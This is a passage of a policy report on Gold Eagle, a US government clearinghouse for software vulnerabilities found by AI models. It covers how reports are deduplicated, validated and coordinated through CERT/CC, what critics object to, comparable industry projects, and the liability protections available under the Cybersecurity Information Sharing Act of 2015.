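Those checks catch only flaws that someone has already recorded. They are less useful when several companies run similar models over the same code in the same week, because none of the findings will have an identifier yet. The software then has to compare the new reports with each other. Matching product names is easy, but two reports can describe the same coding mistake through different symptoms, such as a crash and a data leak. Two crashes in the same part of a program can also have separate causes. If the software wrongly merges two flaws, the second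 may stay open because everyone believes the first patch fixed it. Failing to merge two reports of the same flaw only wastes time, so a careful system would merge reports only when the underlying cause matches. CISA does not appear to have published a method or an error rate.

An AI agent could validate each flaw by trying to reproduce it on an isolated copy of the program. Gold Eagle may well do this, but the published summaries of the fact sheet do not confirm it or mention a human check. Anthropic's May figures included false and overrated findings, which suggests a human check would be worthwhile.

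The overrated findings are also a reason to be wary of automatic ranking, which could push minor flaws to the front of the queue. CISA seems comfortable with automatic ranking in general. Wiley Rein quoted the agency's advice that organizations "automate prioritization wherever possible", and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called in August for "ruthless prioritization". But the agency's four questions for federal patching would not be enough for ranking newly discovered flaws, because one of them concerns known attacks and new flaws will rarely have any.

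#### The case

Ruggiero said that reports go to CERT/CC for "potential" coordinated disclosure, so CERT/CC can decline some. An older CERT/CC help page lists factors that favor taking a case: the vendor has not responded for about two weeks, the flaw affects several vendors, the flaw could cause damage across a whole country, or the reporter wants to stay anonymous. An ordinary flaw in one company's product would meet none of these criteria if the company responds and the reporter is willing to be named. The public accounts do not explain what happens when CERT/CC declines a report of a genuine flaw. Unless someone returns the report to the reporter or forwards it to the vendor, it could stay in the database with nobody working on it.

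Once a case is open, an analyst brings the reporter and the affected vendors into a shared discussion on VINCE. CERT/CC then asks each vendor whether the flaw affects its products and invites an official statement. It tries to involve vendors that do not respond, but cannot compel them to take part. In their July guidance, CISA and the NSA suggested that vendors without their own disclosure program could rely on an outside coordinator, such as CISA, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026).

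The vendor or maintainer normally writes the patch. The government and industry engineers mentioned by the senior official could change that. Their help might be the most useful part of Gold Eagle for overloaded volunteers, who could review a finished fix much faster than they could write one. But the official did not say how many engineers there were or who employed them, and the team does not appear in Ruggiero's statement or in the published summaries of CISA's fact sheet.

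CERT/CC ends many cases with a public vulnerability note. One recent note, *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), shows why one flaw can need many fixes. On Apple computers, the file system can treat "ß" and "ss" as the same, while several archive and packaging programs treat them as different. An attacker can use the other spelling to overwrite a file that a program was supposed to protect. Several vendors had assigned CVE identifiers and issued patches by the time CERT/CC published the note on November 16. The note does not connect the case to Gold Eagle.

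CERT/CC's long-standing policy is to publish 45 days after the initial report, with or without a patch, though it makes exceptions. In its general handbook, the *CVD Guide*, CERT/CC acknowledges that many questions about disclosure have "no single right answer". Gold Eagle raises the new question of whether banks and power companies should hear about a flaw before the public does. The private distribution system that officials were building in July would make this possible. An early warning would let an operator disconnect a vulnerable machine, but every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

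### One flaw and three reports

Suppose two volunteers maintain Millrace, a free library that unpacks compressed files and is included in thousands of products. In the same week, a bank, a cloud provider and a maker of hospital software each scan it with an AI model and find the same flaw. Millrace does not check whether a compressed file contains more data than it declares, so any extra data overwrites neighboring memory.

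On Monday the bank reports a crash. On Wednesday the cloud provider reports that a specially made file lets an attacker run code, and attaches an example of the file. On Friday the hospital supplier reports corrupted memory in an older version of Millrace. The supplier names a different part of the program, because that is where the corruption shows up.

All three companies send their reports to Gold Eagle. The software finds no CVE identifier or earlier case for the flaw and groups the reports because they concern the same library. It then has to work out whether they share a cause. It could add the missing size check to a test copy of Millrace and repeat all three attacks. If all the attacks fail, the reports probably describe one flaw. The merged report would keep the cloud provider's file, which also validates the flaw, and the hospital supplier's version number, which shows the maintainers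 that they have to fix older releases too.

The flaw ranks high because an email attachment could trigger it and many products contain the library. CERT/CC would probably take the case for the same reason. An analyst opens the case on VINCE, writes to the two volunteers and invites the three companies to join. The main benefit of the clearinghouse for the volunteers is that they receive one tested report instead of three untested ones.

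The volunteers finish a patch in 12 days. Meanwhile the analyst looks for companies that use Millrace in their products. There is no complete list of them, just as there was none for Log4j in 2021. Sixty companies join the case. On day 45 the volunteers release the patch, and CERT/CC publishes a note with the CVE identifier and each company's status. By then 35 of the 60 have an update ready. A hospital that uses a product from one of the other 25 is still exposed, and attackers can now study the patch to find the flaw. Gold Eagle has little influence over this part of the process.

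The steps before the case opens follow CISA's and Ruggiero's accounts, but the method of merging and testing is a guess. The later steps follow CERT/CC's usual practice, and their numbers are invented.

The bank is free to email the volunteers directly instead. If it does, Gold Eagle receives only two of the three reports, and the volunteers hear about the flaw twice. Gold Eagle also hasn't saved anyone the work of scanning. If the three companies had shared their plans beforehand, two of them could have spent the week on other libraries.

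### Gold Eagle compared with Section 2(d)

Section 2(d) lists avoiding such repeated scans as its first task, but at the end of August this was still only a promise. At the launch, Cybersecurity Dive described the aim as spreading researchers and their AI tools across as wide a range of software as possible. Officials did not explain how a company would register its plans or who would tell it to scan something else, and CISA's August definition of Gold Eagle does not include scanning. Deduplication is a poor substitute because it merges the reports only after three companies have each paid for the same scan.

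The order also requires the clearinghouse to discover vulnerabilities. The senior official said Mythos and other closed models would help, but the software CISA described processes vulnerabilities that others have found. Until the government or its partners use Gold Eagle to run their own searches, Gold Eagle depends on companies and researchers to find vulnerabilities and choose to report them.

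Validation is the task that the launched system most clearly performs. The senior official said in July that validation was under way, and CISA listed it as a main function in August. These statements are the only evidence, since neither source published how many flaws Gold Eagle had confirmed or rejected.

Prioritization was partly in place. The White House said that Gold Eagle had begun to prioritize vulnerabilities, and Ruggiero described software that ranks reports, which helps CERT/CC's analysts decide what to read first. Section 2(d) also calls for prioritizing fixes and patches, which would help operators that cannot install every update they receive. The White House said that Gold Eagle "will" deliver information prioritized in this way.

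Whether Gold Eagle coordinates repairs depends on what counts as part of it. The order let Bessent use an existing body, so he can argue that the clearinghouse coordinates repairs through CERT/CC. But CERT/CC and CISA were already doing this before June 2, and the August accounts add only faster sorting of incoming reports. Steptoe's client alert, *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, described the clearinghouse's role alongside the existing programs as "still developing".

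Gold Eagle leaves vendors and maintainers to distribute patches. It was meant to provide a secure system for passing on information about flaws, but officials were still building that system at the launch and do not appear to have announced its completion by the end of August.

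## August to December 2026: objections to Gold Eagle and its record so far

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked specialists for their views on Gold Eagle. Most doubted it could do more than a small part of the work described in Section 2(d), and some saw no need for it. A few thought it could be moderately useful if it chose its tasks carefully.

Three of these specialists made most of the arguments. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities. Dan Lorenc runs Chainguard, a company that sells secured open-source software and has its own project for coordinating fixes. Alex Stamos is the chief security officer of Corridor, which sells security for AI-assisted coding. All three have a commercial interest in how companies deal with vulnerabilities, though it doesn't lead them to the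 same conclusions.

### Scanning by people outside the clearinghouse

Moussouris objected that deconfliction "only works on the people inside the tent", because a researcher who has never heard of Gold Eagle will scan whatever looks interesting and write to the maintainer directly. In her Luta Security post, *Gold Eagle*, she expected only that participants might waste less computing power on the same targets. She told Cybersecurity Dive that the government could more realistically coordinate its own agencies' scans.

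Events at the Linux kernel support her. In May 2026 Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that people running the same AI tools kept sending the list duplicate findings. Few of those researchers would have registered their plans with the Treasury first.

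Partial coverage could still be useful. If a dozen companies with the best models and the most computing power agreed to divide up the work, they could use the time they saved to scan a lot of neglected software. But this argument was more convincing in April, when only Anthropic and its chosen partners had Mythos, than in the autumn, when many more people could use powerful models. Officials do not appear to have announced any system for dividing up scans, so there is no later evidence for or against the argument.

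### False reports and duplicate reports

Lorenc thought the worry about validation was "probably a bit outdated", because organizations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. The history of cURL, a free tool for transferring data, fits his account. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's bug bounty in January 2026 because it drew so many worthless AI-written reports. By the summer Stenberg saw the value of AI tools for finding flaws, according to Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation.

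Robinson told Poireault that maintainers had faced an influx of genuine findings since the spring, when Mythos came out. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had gone from receiving about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70.

Anthropic's May figures also support Lorenc on whether reported flaws are real, but the model rated their severity much less reliably. Moussouris noted that Anthropic still relied on people to validate its findings. A clearinghouse would therefore add little if it only confirmed that flaws exist, but it could save maintainers a good deal of time if it corrected the severity ratings.

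Merging duplicates probably matters more. Robinson is also chief technology officer of Akrites, an industry project that coordinates fixes for open-source software. By August, Akrites had already received thousands of reports, and he estimated that 30% were duplicates (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). If the reports reach Gold Eagle, it can merge duplicates without persuading anyone to change what they scan.

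### Too few analysts

People still have to review the reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure. Moussouris said that CERT/CC was "not currently funded with enough analysts to handle a program of this size". Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait weeks or months for review. CISA sponsors CERT/CC's reporting work, and the White House promised only "existing" resources at the launch. Neither appears to have announced extra money for CERT/CC since.

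A small calculation shows how quickly a shortage of analysts leads to a long delay. It uses invented numbers of reports and analysts, Robinson's estimate of the duplicate rate for Akrites, and a false-report rate that roughly matches Anthropic's May figures.

| Illustrative monthly figures | Reports |
|---|---|
| Reports that arrive | 2,000 |
| Left after software merges duplicates (30%) | 1,400 |
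| Left after software removes false reports (10%) | 1,260 |
| Reviewed by 15 analysts, at 2 a day for 20 days | 600 |
| Added to the backlog | 660 |

After six months, 3,960 reports would be waiting. If the analysts worked through them in order, a new report would wait more than six months for its first review. The wait would pass CERT/CC's usual 45-day publication deadline during the second month.

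Without the software, the backlog would grow by 1,400 reports a month, so the software more than halves the growth. The clearinghouse would need 32 analysts to stop the growth entirely. This estimate is optimistic because it includes only the first review. An analyst coordinating 60 vendors afterward could spend weeks on a single flaw.

Good ranking would make the shortage less dangerous. If a fifth of the 1,260 reports were urgent and the software identified them correctly, the 15 analysts could review them in less than half the month. Less urgent reports would wait longer, and some might never be reviewed. But software that overrates severity as often as Mythos did would fill the urgent pile with minor flaws.

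Moussouris advised the government, "Don't boil the ocean". She wanted it to accept that one organization cannot come close to handling all critical infrastructure software and key open-source packages, and to build capacity deliberately. The order sets no limit on the software covered, which encourages the government to take on too much at once.

CISA's switch to VINCE-NT in September may have moved part of the problem from CERT/CC to CISA. CISA's own disclosure team now manages the cases people report to the agency, which should leave CERT/CC with less to do. But CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025 and does not appear to have said how many people work on disclosure. VINCE-NT's automation will help with publishing advisories, but that is probably not the slowest step.

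### A central store of unpatched flaws

Moussouris also warned that a database of unpatched vulnerabilities would attract criminals and foreign governments. They could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place" instead of breaking into more than a thousand projects and companies. Many reports come with a demonstration of the attack, so a thief might not have to write an exploit. She questioned the government's care with secrets because keys to CISA's Amazon cloud accounts had sat in a public GitHub repository for six months.

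The finder, the vendor and any coordinator already have their own records of these flaws, though. *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, the founding letter of the Akrites project, argued that each additional party that knows about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely, and proposed one confidential place to coordinate discovery and repair. By that reasoning, a single clearinghouse would be safer than dozens of separate lists. But Gold Eagle adds another list unless the other organizations give up theirs, and none of them seems likely to.

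An attacker with a capable AI model could find some of the same flaws without stealing anything. But a theft would save the attacker the work of searching and might reveal which flaws the government considers most dangerous.

CISA promised that VINCE-NT would make reporting "safer" and gave it tools for secure messaging and file sharing. CISA did not answer French's questions about the security improvements. Old case data remains in the original VINCE, so there are now two systems to protect. Gold Eagle could reduce the damage from a breach by deleting exploit code after validation or leaving technical details with the vendor. SC Media noted at the launch that the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data, and the administration does not appear to have published rules for this since.

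Companies may also hesitate to report an unpatched flaw because they are unsure what legal protection they would have. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that participation could be one of the clearinghouse's biggest challenges for this reason.

### Treasury's lead and CISA's losses

Moussouris's objection to the Treasury was about trust. Researchers, maintainers and vendors have worked with CERT/CC for decades and also know CISA, while the Treasury has "neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". Her objection is especially valid for open-source maintainers, many of whom live outside the United States and have no reason to deal with a finance ministry.

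In a related argument, Stamos said Congress had given CISA the task of warning people about vulnerabilities, but the Trump administration had then hollowed out the agency, ended an important collaboration mechanism and frozen many partnerships with infrastructure operators. The mechanism was probably the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which let companies and agencies talk in private until the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in March 2025. Stamos would rehire CISA's former staff and rebuild the relationships.

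The main reason for choosing the Treasury is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's head of security, told Poireault that banks had contacted Chainguard because frontier models were finding vulnerabilities the banks "are not equipped to fix". The Treasury already leads on the financial sector's security, so it knew many of the companies with findings to share. That is a plausible reason for the Treasury to start the clearinghouse, but a weaker one for it to run the clearinghouse permanently, because the next serious flaw could just as easily be in hospital or water software.

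The choice of Treasury to lead may matter less in practice than the critics feared. CISA and CERT/CC deal with researchers and vendors, so someone who reports a flaw might never speak to a Treasury official. CISA strengthened this arrangement in September when it took over its reporting platform. But that doesn't resolve Stamos's complaint, since CISA is doing the work with fewer people while Treasury has the formal lead.

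### Akrites, Athena and Lightwell

Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, questioned the need for a separate clearinghouse when the government could give more resources to existing ones. Stamos went further and said that the private sector was "doing a great job". He also wants to rebuild CISA, which is consistent if he meant that companies should find and fix flaws while CISA warns the public.

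When Gold Eagle opened, three industry projects were already working on parts of the same problem. According to Luta Security, Akrites coordinates disclosure, Athena orchestrates findings and Lightwell sells the fix.

The Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation launched Akrites on June 25 with more than 20 founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Citi and JPMorganChase. Each member pays a fee and lends one to ten engineers to a shared response team, which gives maintainers a single point of contact and helps write fixes. Akrites promises to act as "the maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no maintainer. Its platform builds on VINCE and adds language models to merge reports and create patches.

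Athena, which Chainguard announced in mid-June, starts earlier in the process. Members submit flaws through an encrypted portal. According to Chainguard, the later steps are to build a fix in secret, have security companies block attacks on the flaw in the meantime, and flag customers who still run a vulnerable version. Athena then hands the fix to Akrites, which takes it to the original project.

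IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Lightwell in May and committed $5 billion to it. It serves Red Hat's business customers whose versions of open-source packages are at risk. For example, a bank that can't move to the newest version of a package could pay for a repaired copy of its old one.

| Project | Who runs it | Main job | Main difference from Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA and others | Sort reports and pass them on for disclosure | Covers commercial software and has government information about threats |
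| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Get fixes into open-source projects | Has members' engineers to write fixes |
| Athena | Chainguard | Build fixes and protect users before disclosure | Shields members while the flaw is still secret |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Supply repaired packages to businesses | Serves paying customers |

These projects have published more about their work than Gold Eagle has. *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), an article in The Hacker News by Chainguard itself, reports that Athena had taken in more than 40,000 findings across over 500 projects and produced more than 2,000 patches. In one six-hour run with Mythos, Athena validated more than a dozen flaws in a single project, most of which let an attacker run code without logging in.

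Athena disclosed very little of this at first. It planned to begin on September 28 with about 50 findings, chosen because the stakes were low. The company wrote that responsible disclosure at this scale was the bottleneck, and that producing fixes never had been. A vendor's own figures deserve some caution, but Athena had little to gain from admitting that it had thousands of undisclosed findings.

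Chainguard's *Expanding Athena* said that about 6% of findings from "one major program" get into the original projects, and guessed that even good disclosure might reach only half of the projects. The program may well be Anthropic's, since Moussouris counted 97 patches for nearly 1,600 valid reported bugs, which is also about 6%. She added that Anthropic's public dashboard had not changed since May 22, so the true number was probably higher by the time she wrote. Private coordinators were making progress but had not solved the problem, so calling their work "a great job" seems too generous.

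The people who run these projects generally don't want Gold Eagle to go away, either. Akrites' founding letter promised to align with government efforts. Lorenc hoped to work with the clearinghouse and expected "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". He did not think anyone would report to it first, but saw it as the place to go when a flaw needs national coordination.

As far as the public record shows, the flowchart does not exist yet. A bank with a new finding in the autumn of 2026 could send it to the maintainer, Akrites, Athena, CERT/CC, VINCE-NT or Gold Eagle. Sending it to several would create the duplicates that all of them are trying to remove. The Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA*, which announced an alliance for financial companies, warned that separate efforts risked fragmentation and new dependence on particular suppliers. Another alliance could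 add to that fragmentation, though OSERA hopes to set common standards for fixes from different suppliers.

### What a government clearinghouse could add

Supporters' best argument for a government role is that the government has some information companies lack about which industries foreign spies want to sabotage and which ones criminal gangs are targeting. Suppose a flaw in a little-known pump controller has a middling severity score, but intelligence agencies know that a foreign military is studying that controller. The flaw should then move to the front of the queue, but neither Akrites nor the manufacturer could work that out alone.

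Moussouris doubted that central ranking would work well, because hospitals, banks and federal agencies have different needs and no single order of patching would always suit them all. She thought two or possibly three of the four questions in CISA's June directive depended on the organization. CISA evidently disagrees, because it answers three of them itself. But she is right that the same flaw can be serious for a hospital and hardly matter to a bank. The clearinghouse could report what attackers are doing and let each organization combine that with what it knows about its own systems.

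Others argued that Gold Eagle was working on the wrong problem. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that every security team he had worked with already had more repairs than it could complete, and that coordination "does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" needed for fixes. Justin Beals of Strike Graph wanted a system that also measured whether anyone had installed the patches and held someone responsible.

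Krell's argument is correct about the total number of fixes, but which fixes are made also matters. The infrastructure company that received 50 patches and could install only three would still install three after hearing from Gold Eagle, though good advice would help it choose better ones. Gunter Ollmann of Cobalt, who cautiously welcomed the program, said defenders would need to see how its AI models rank severity before they could judge that advice.

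The specialists most favored publicizing patches. Lorenc called telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it "a really important role for the government". For example, developers had already fixed all of his own project's first 50 findings in the current version, sometimes years earlier, but nobody had requested CVE identifiers, so scanning tools couldn't warn users of older versions, which were still running in many places. The developers reasonably tell those users to upgrade, but some can't do so quickly. A national clearinghouse could tell them that the flaw exists and that someone has made a patch for the old version.

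Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, thought shared information would be especially valuable to local governments and other small operators that cannot look for threats themselves. These organizations are unlikely to join Akrites or buy from Red Hat. They may also have no one to read Gold Eagle's advice, so it would have to be short and name the affected products.

Gold Eagle could also help open-source volunteers by sending them fewer, better reports, or by lending them the engineers that officials mentioned at the launch. Akrites already does something similar with its members' engineers, so the government might get more for its money by adding people to that team. Moussouris wanted broader changes, including public money for maintainers and laws that make commercial vendors liable for insecure software, both of which would probably require Congress to act.

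### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The two PHP flaws that CISA later ordered agencies to fix show how little time a coordinator may have, because details leaked before the fixes were out. Leaks have become more dangerous because an attacker may need only a hint. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw, such as a code change that quietly adds a missing check, into a working exploit. Traditional embargoes, in which everyone who knows about a flaw stays silent until the patch is ready, rely on outsiders needing time to understand such clues. Madhavapeddy concluded that open-source projects need to produce and release patches faster.

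In a case like this, Gold Eagle could limit how many people know about the flaw before it leaks, although sending early warnings to banks and power companies would increase that number. After a leak, it could tell operators how to protect their machines until a patch arrived. This guidance has to go out within hours, so a clearinghouse with a backlog of weeks would be too late unless it had a separate emergency process.

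It is unclear whether Gold Eagle played any part in the PHP response. In its known actions, CISA used its catalog and its power over civilian agencies, both of which predate the clearinghouse. The researchers who found the flaws were not required to report them to Gold Eagle.

### Results from September to December

CISA made two relevant changes in September. The first was VINCE-NT. The second was its announcement that it would stop publishing its weekly list of new vulnerabilities at the end of the month, after more than 22 years (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). CISA described this as part of a shift to sorting flaws by risk instead of severity. The change fits the idea behind Gold Eagle, since a complete list is of little use to someone who can act on only a few entries. CISA did not attribute either change to the clearinghouse.

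No figures for Gold Eagle's reports, confirmed flaws or completed patches appear to have come out between September and early December 2026. In that period, officials also do not appear to have credited it with a particular fix, named new partners or announced funding for it. Officials may be keeping some of its achievements quiet, and unpatched flaws do need to stay secret. But that need does not explain the lack of totals, since Anthropic and Chainguard both published totals of their own without revealing the flaws.

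Moussouris had asked the government in the summer to "establish a baseline now", meaning that it should record how long fixes took before the program could affect them. Otherwise, she said, nobody would know whether it had helped. She suggested measuring the share of flaws fixed, the time to patch and how often bugs come back. Akrites' founders proposed to judge their own project by how many users install a patch, because publication alone protects nobody. A useful public report on Gold Eagle would include at least these figures:

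- the number of reports received, and the shares that proved to be duplicates or false
- the typical wait before an analyst reviews a report
- the typical time from report to patch, with open-source and commercial software counted separately
- the share of known users who have installed the patch after 30 and 90 days
- the number of flaws that attackers used before a patch was available
- the number of times the software wrongly merged two different flaws

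CISA could probably produce some of these already, because it advertised better case metrics as a feature of VINCE-NT. Records from the original VINCE, which go back to 2020, could still provide a baseline. But maintainers now receive so many more reports because of AI that the average time to patch could rise even if Gold Eagle were helping. A fairer comparison would be between similar flaws that did and did not go through the clearinghouse, as long as Gold Eagle did not receive the easier ones.

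### The breach at FinCEN

In late November, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, took some of its systems offline after an unauthorized user got into part of them. The breach came up on December 1 at a House Financial Services Committee hearing with four financial regulators, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026). The article does not connect the breach to Gold Eagle, whose known reporting platforms belong to CERT/CC and CISA.

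Representative Maxine Waters of California, the committee's senior Democrat, cited the breach as a reason to doubt that the administration's financial regulators were taking cyber threats seriously. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, told the committee that his agency, also part of the Treasury, used the department's cybersecurity resources and was looking critically at its own public websites. Waters said Congress would no longer "turn a blind eye to cyber threats" from January.

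## Legal protection for companies that share flaws, up to the December 11 deadline

A company that reports a flaw in its own systems creates evidence that it knew about the flaw. Two days after Gold Eagle's launch, Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that sending vulnerabilities to the clearinghouse could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the main federal law meant to reduce such risks, has lapsed twice and will expire again on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it.

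### Why a company might keep quiet

Suppose a hospital reports that outsiders can reach its patient records through an old file server. If someone steals the records a month later, patients could sue and cite the report as proof that the hospital knew of the danger. A regulator could ask why the hospital had left the server open. A journalist or a competitor could request the report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to many federal records.

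The report might also draw on an audit that the hospital's lawyers commissioned. Legal privilege lets a client keep much of its lawyers' confidential advice out of court, but the client can lose that privilege by showing the advice to an outsider. Antitrust law is a concern when competitors work together on security, because they could use the same meetings to fix prices. Finding or reporting a flaw could also breach a contract, since some software licenses forbid customers to test the product or disclose its weaknesses.

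In September 2025, just before the law first expired, business groups including two bankers' associations warned Congress that companies might share less "for fear of legal exposure", in a letter published by SIFMA (2025), a securities industry group. The letter is weak evidence of how much companies would hold back, because most would welcome more protection from lawsuits. The Government Accountability Office, which has less of a stake, relayed a similar concern from experts in a November 20, 2026 report on AI and cybersecurity. The experts were concerned that uncertainty about liability was a key reason for companies' reluctance to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

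### What the 2015 law protects

The law protects two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as the address of a server that controls malware, a method of getting past a security control, or a security vulnerability. A "defensive measure" is something applied to a computer system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat or vulnerability, such as a patch or a rule that blocks malicious traffic. The definition excludes measures that break into or seriously harm someone else's system without consent, so the law does not protect a company that hacks its attacker.

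The first definition includes vulnerabilities, even those nobody has exploited, which matters for Gold Eagle. The federal program built on the law, Automated Indicator Sharing, mostly deals with signs of attack. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) quotes the program's narrower definition of an indicator, which requires a sign that an attack is coming, under way or already over.

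Protection depends on several conditions:

- The company must share the information for a cybersecurity purpose.
- It must check for personal information about specific people and remove any that it knows is not directly related to the threat.
- It must guard the information against unauthorized access.
- If it sends the information to the federal government electronically and wants protection from lawsuits, it must normally use the Department of Homeland Security's official process. This can take in automated feeds, web forms and email. The exceptions are follow-up discussions of something already shared and a regulated company's messages to its own federal regulator about a threat.

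A company that shares with another company does not need the federal channel.

| Risk | What the law provides | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must dismiss suits over the sharing itself | Suits over the flaw, a break-in or a slow repair |
| Regulators | Agencies at every level of government may not use the shared information to regulate lawful activities | Anything a regulator learns in another way |
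| Public records requests | The shared information is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws | Other records about the same flaw |
| Loss of privilege | Giving the information to the federal government does not waive privilege | Giving it to a private organization might |
| Antitrust | Companies may exchange threat information and help each other with defense | Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts |
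| Contracts | Companies may share despite other laws | Confidentiality and license terms, which the law leaves in force |

The legal protection covers lawsuits over sharing a flaw, but not over leaving it unfixed. For example, if a software vendor sues a bank for telling the government about a flaw, the bank can ask the court to dismiss the case, but the law gives it no defense if customers sue because it left the flaw open for six months.

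The limit on regulators covers a company's "lawful" activities and what it does to follow mandatory standards, so a regulator could argue that it doesn't cover breaking a security rule. Agencies may also use shared information when they write new rules, and the government may use it to investigate certain crimes, including identity theft and espionage.

The law creates no duty to share information or to act on it. A utility that receives Gold Eagle's warnings but cannot install every patch would not break this law by skipping some, though it could still have duties under other laws.

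### Whether a report to Gold Eagle qualifies

A typical report to Gold Eagle describes a vulnerability and perhaps a way to exploit it, and the statute's definition covers both. It is less clear whether the reporting channel qualifies for protection. In July K&L Gates warned that protection is not automatic. A report sent through a university-run platform may not count as sharing with the federal government or satisfy the official process.

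At the time, reports went through VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon runs. If the university counts as a private organization, a bank that reported there may have been protected from lawsuits, because private organizations can share with each other directly. But the rules on privilege and regulatory use might not have covered the report, because they apply to information that a company gives the government. If Carnegie Mellon was acting for the government, those rules probably applied, but protection from lawsuits then depended on whether VINCE was part of the Homeland Security process.

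CISA's switch to its own platform, VINCE-NT, in September probably helped, because a company that uses it can better argue that it is sharing with the Department of Homeland Security. But CISA does not appear to have said whether VINCE-NT or Gold Eagle's own intake is part of the official process. An email to a Treasury official would usually be riskier, because the Treasury does not run that process.

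#### Confidentiality and regulatory use

K&L Gates also found no guidance on the confidentiality of reports, and advised companies to consider how regulators might use them. As a federally funded research center, the Software Engineering Institute must be independent and generally can't compete with private companies, which makes it a sensible place to keep sensitive reports. But it must also fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Department of War, and K&L Gates thought this might conflict with what companies expect. The firm also questioned how the Treasury could assign work to a center that another department sponsors.

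Regulatory use is a particular concern for banks because the Treasury leads Gold Eagle and also includes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The Comptroller may not use a report that qualifies under the 2015 law against a bank's lawful activities, but no published Gold Eagle rule appears to stop Treasury staff from passing on a report that does not qualify.

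The administration could settle much of this by publishing terms of participation. Wiley Rein suggested in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* that such terms, or other administration policies, might protect companies if the 2015 law expires or does not cover the sharing. The administration does not appear to have published any such terms by early December. A contract could limit what the government does with a report, but it could not make a court dismiss a lawsuit by someone who never signed it.

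K&L Gates pointed to another option, the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, which shields approved submissions from FOIA requests and regulatory use. The program is based on a 2002 law with no expiry date, so a lapse in December would not affect it. But a company has to request the protection, and the government has to confirm that the information qualifies. The program seems better suited to a power company describing its own control system than to a cloud provider reporting flaws in 200 open-source projects.

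Independent researchers have limited legal protection. As K&L Gates noted, the Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith researchers does not stop a vendor from suing them or a state from prosecuting them, and any administration can change the policy.

### A community bank with two flaws

Suppose Alder Creek Bank, an invented community bank, checks its systems with an AI tool and finds two problems. Its online banking software, supplied by a vendor, lets a logged-in customer open other customers' statements by changing a number in the web address. The bank's staff have also left a backup server open to the internet with its default password.

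The vendor's flaw is worth reporting because 300 other banks use the same software. Alder Creek writes a description and takes screenshots, which show three customers' names and balances. It has to black out the names and balances, since they have nothing to do with how the flaw works. It then files the report through VINCE-NT.

If the vendor sues, the bank can argue that the law protects its report. The vendor can answer that the contract forbids customers to disclose flaws and that the law leaves contracts in force. A court would have to decide which provision prevails. The vendor could also object to the test itself, because a company needs written consent to monitor systems other than its own, and the online banking software may run on the vendor's computers. Alder Creek would avoid most of these problems by getting permission to test and telling the vendor first, as coordinated disclosure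 normally requires.

The open server probably counts as a vulnerability too, because the statute's definition includes weaknesses in procedures. But Gold Eagle could do almost nothing with the report, because no vendor has to write a patch and no other bank has the same server. Alder Creek should disconnect the server, change the password and check the logs for intruders. If the default password came from a supplier's installation guide, however, other banks may have made the same mistake, and a report about the guide would be useful.

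If Alder Creek describes the server in its report anyway, the law limits what regulators can do with that report, but an examiner who finds the server during a routine inspection can still criticize the bank. If the logs show that someone copied customer records, the bank also has a security incident. Federal rules give banks 36 hours to notify their main regulator of a serious incident, and state laws may require them to notify customers. The 2015 law does not replace these duties.

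The law gives Alder Creek useful but incomplete protection for the vendor's flaw. The bank's greatest legal risk with the server comes from leaving it open, and no sharing law can remove that risk.

### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress gave the law a ten-year term, which ended on September 30, 2025. The protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, when Congress extended them through January 30, 2026. They lapsed again from January 31 to February 3, and the next extension ran through September 30, 2026.

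In Business Roundtable's *Multi-Association CISA 2015 CR Letter*, business groups asked House leaders to include the law in the next stopgap funding bill. A stopgap keeps the government running for a few weeks or months when Congress has not finished its annual spending bills. The September stopgap moved the law's expiry date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Because the extensions have come in spending bills, the law can lapse over a budget dispute unrelated to cybersecurity.

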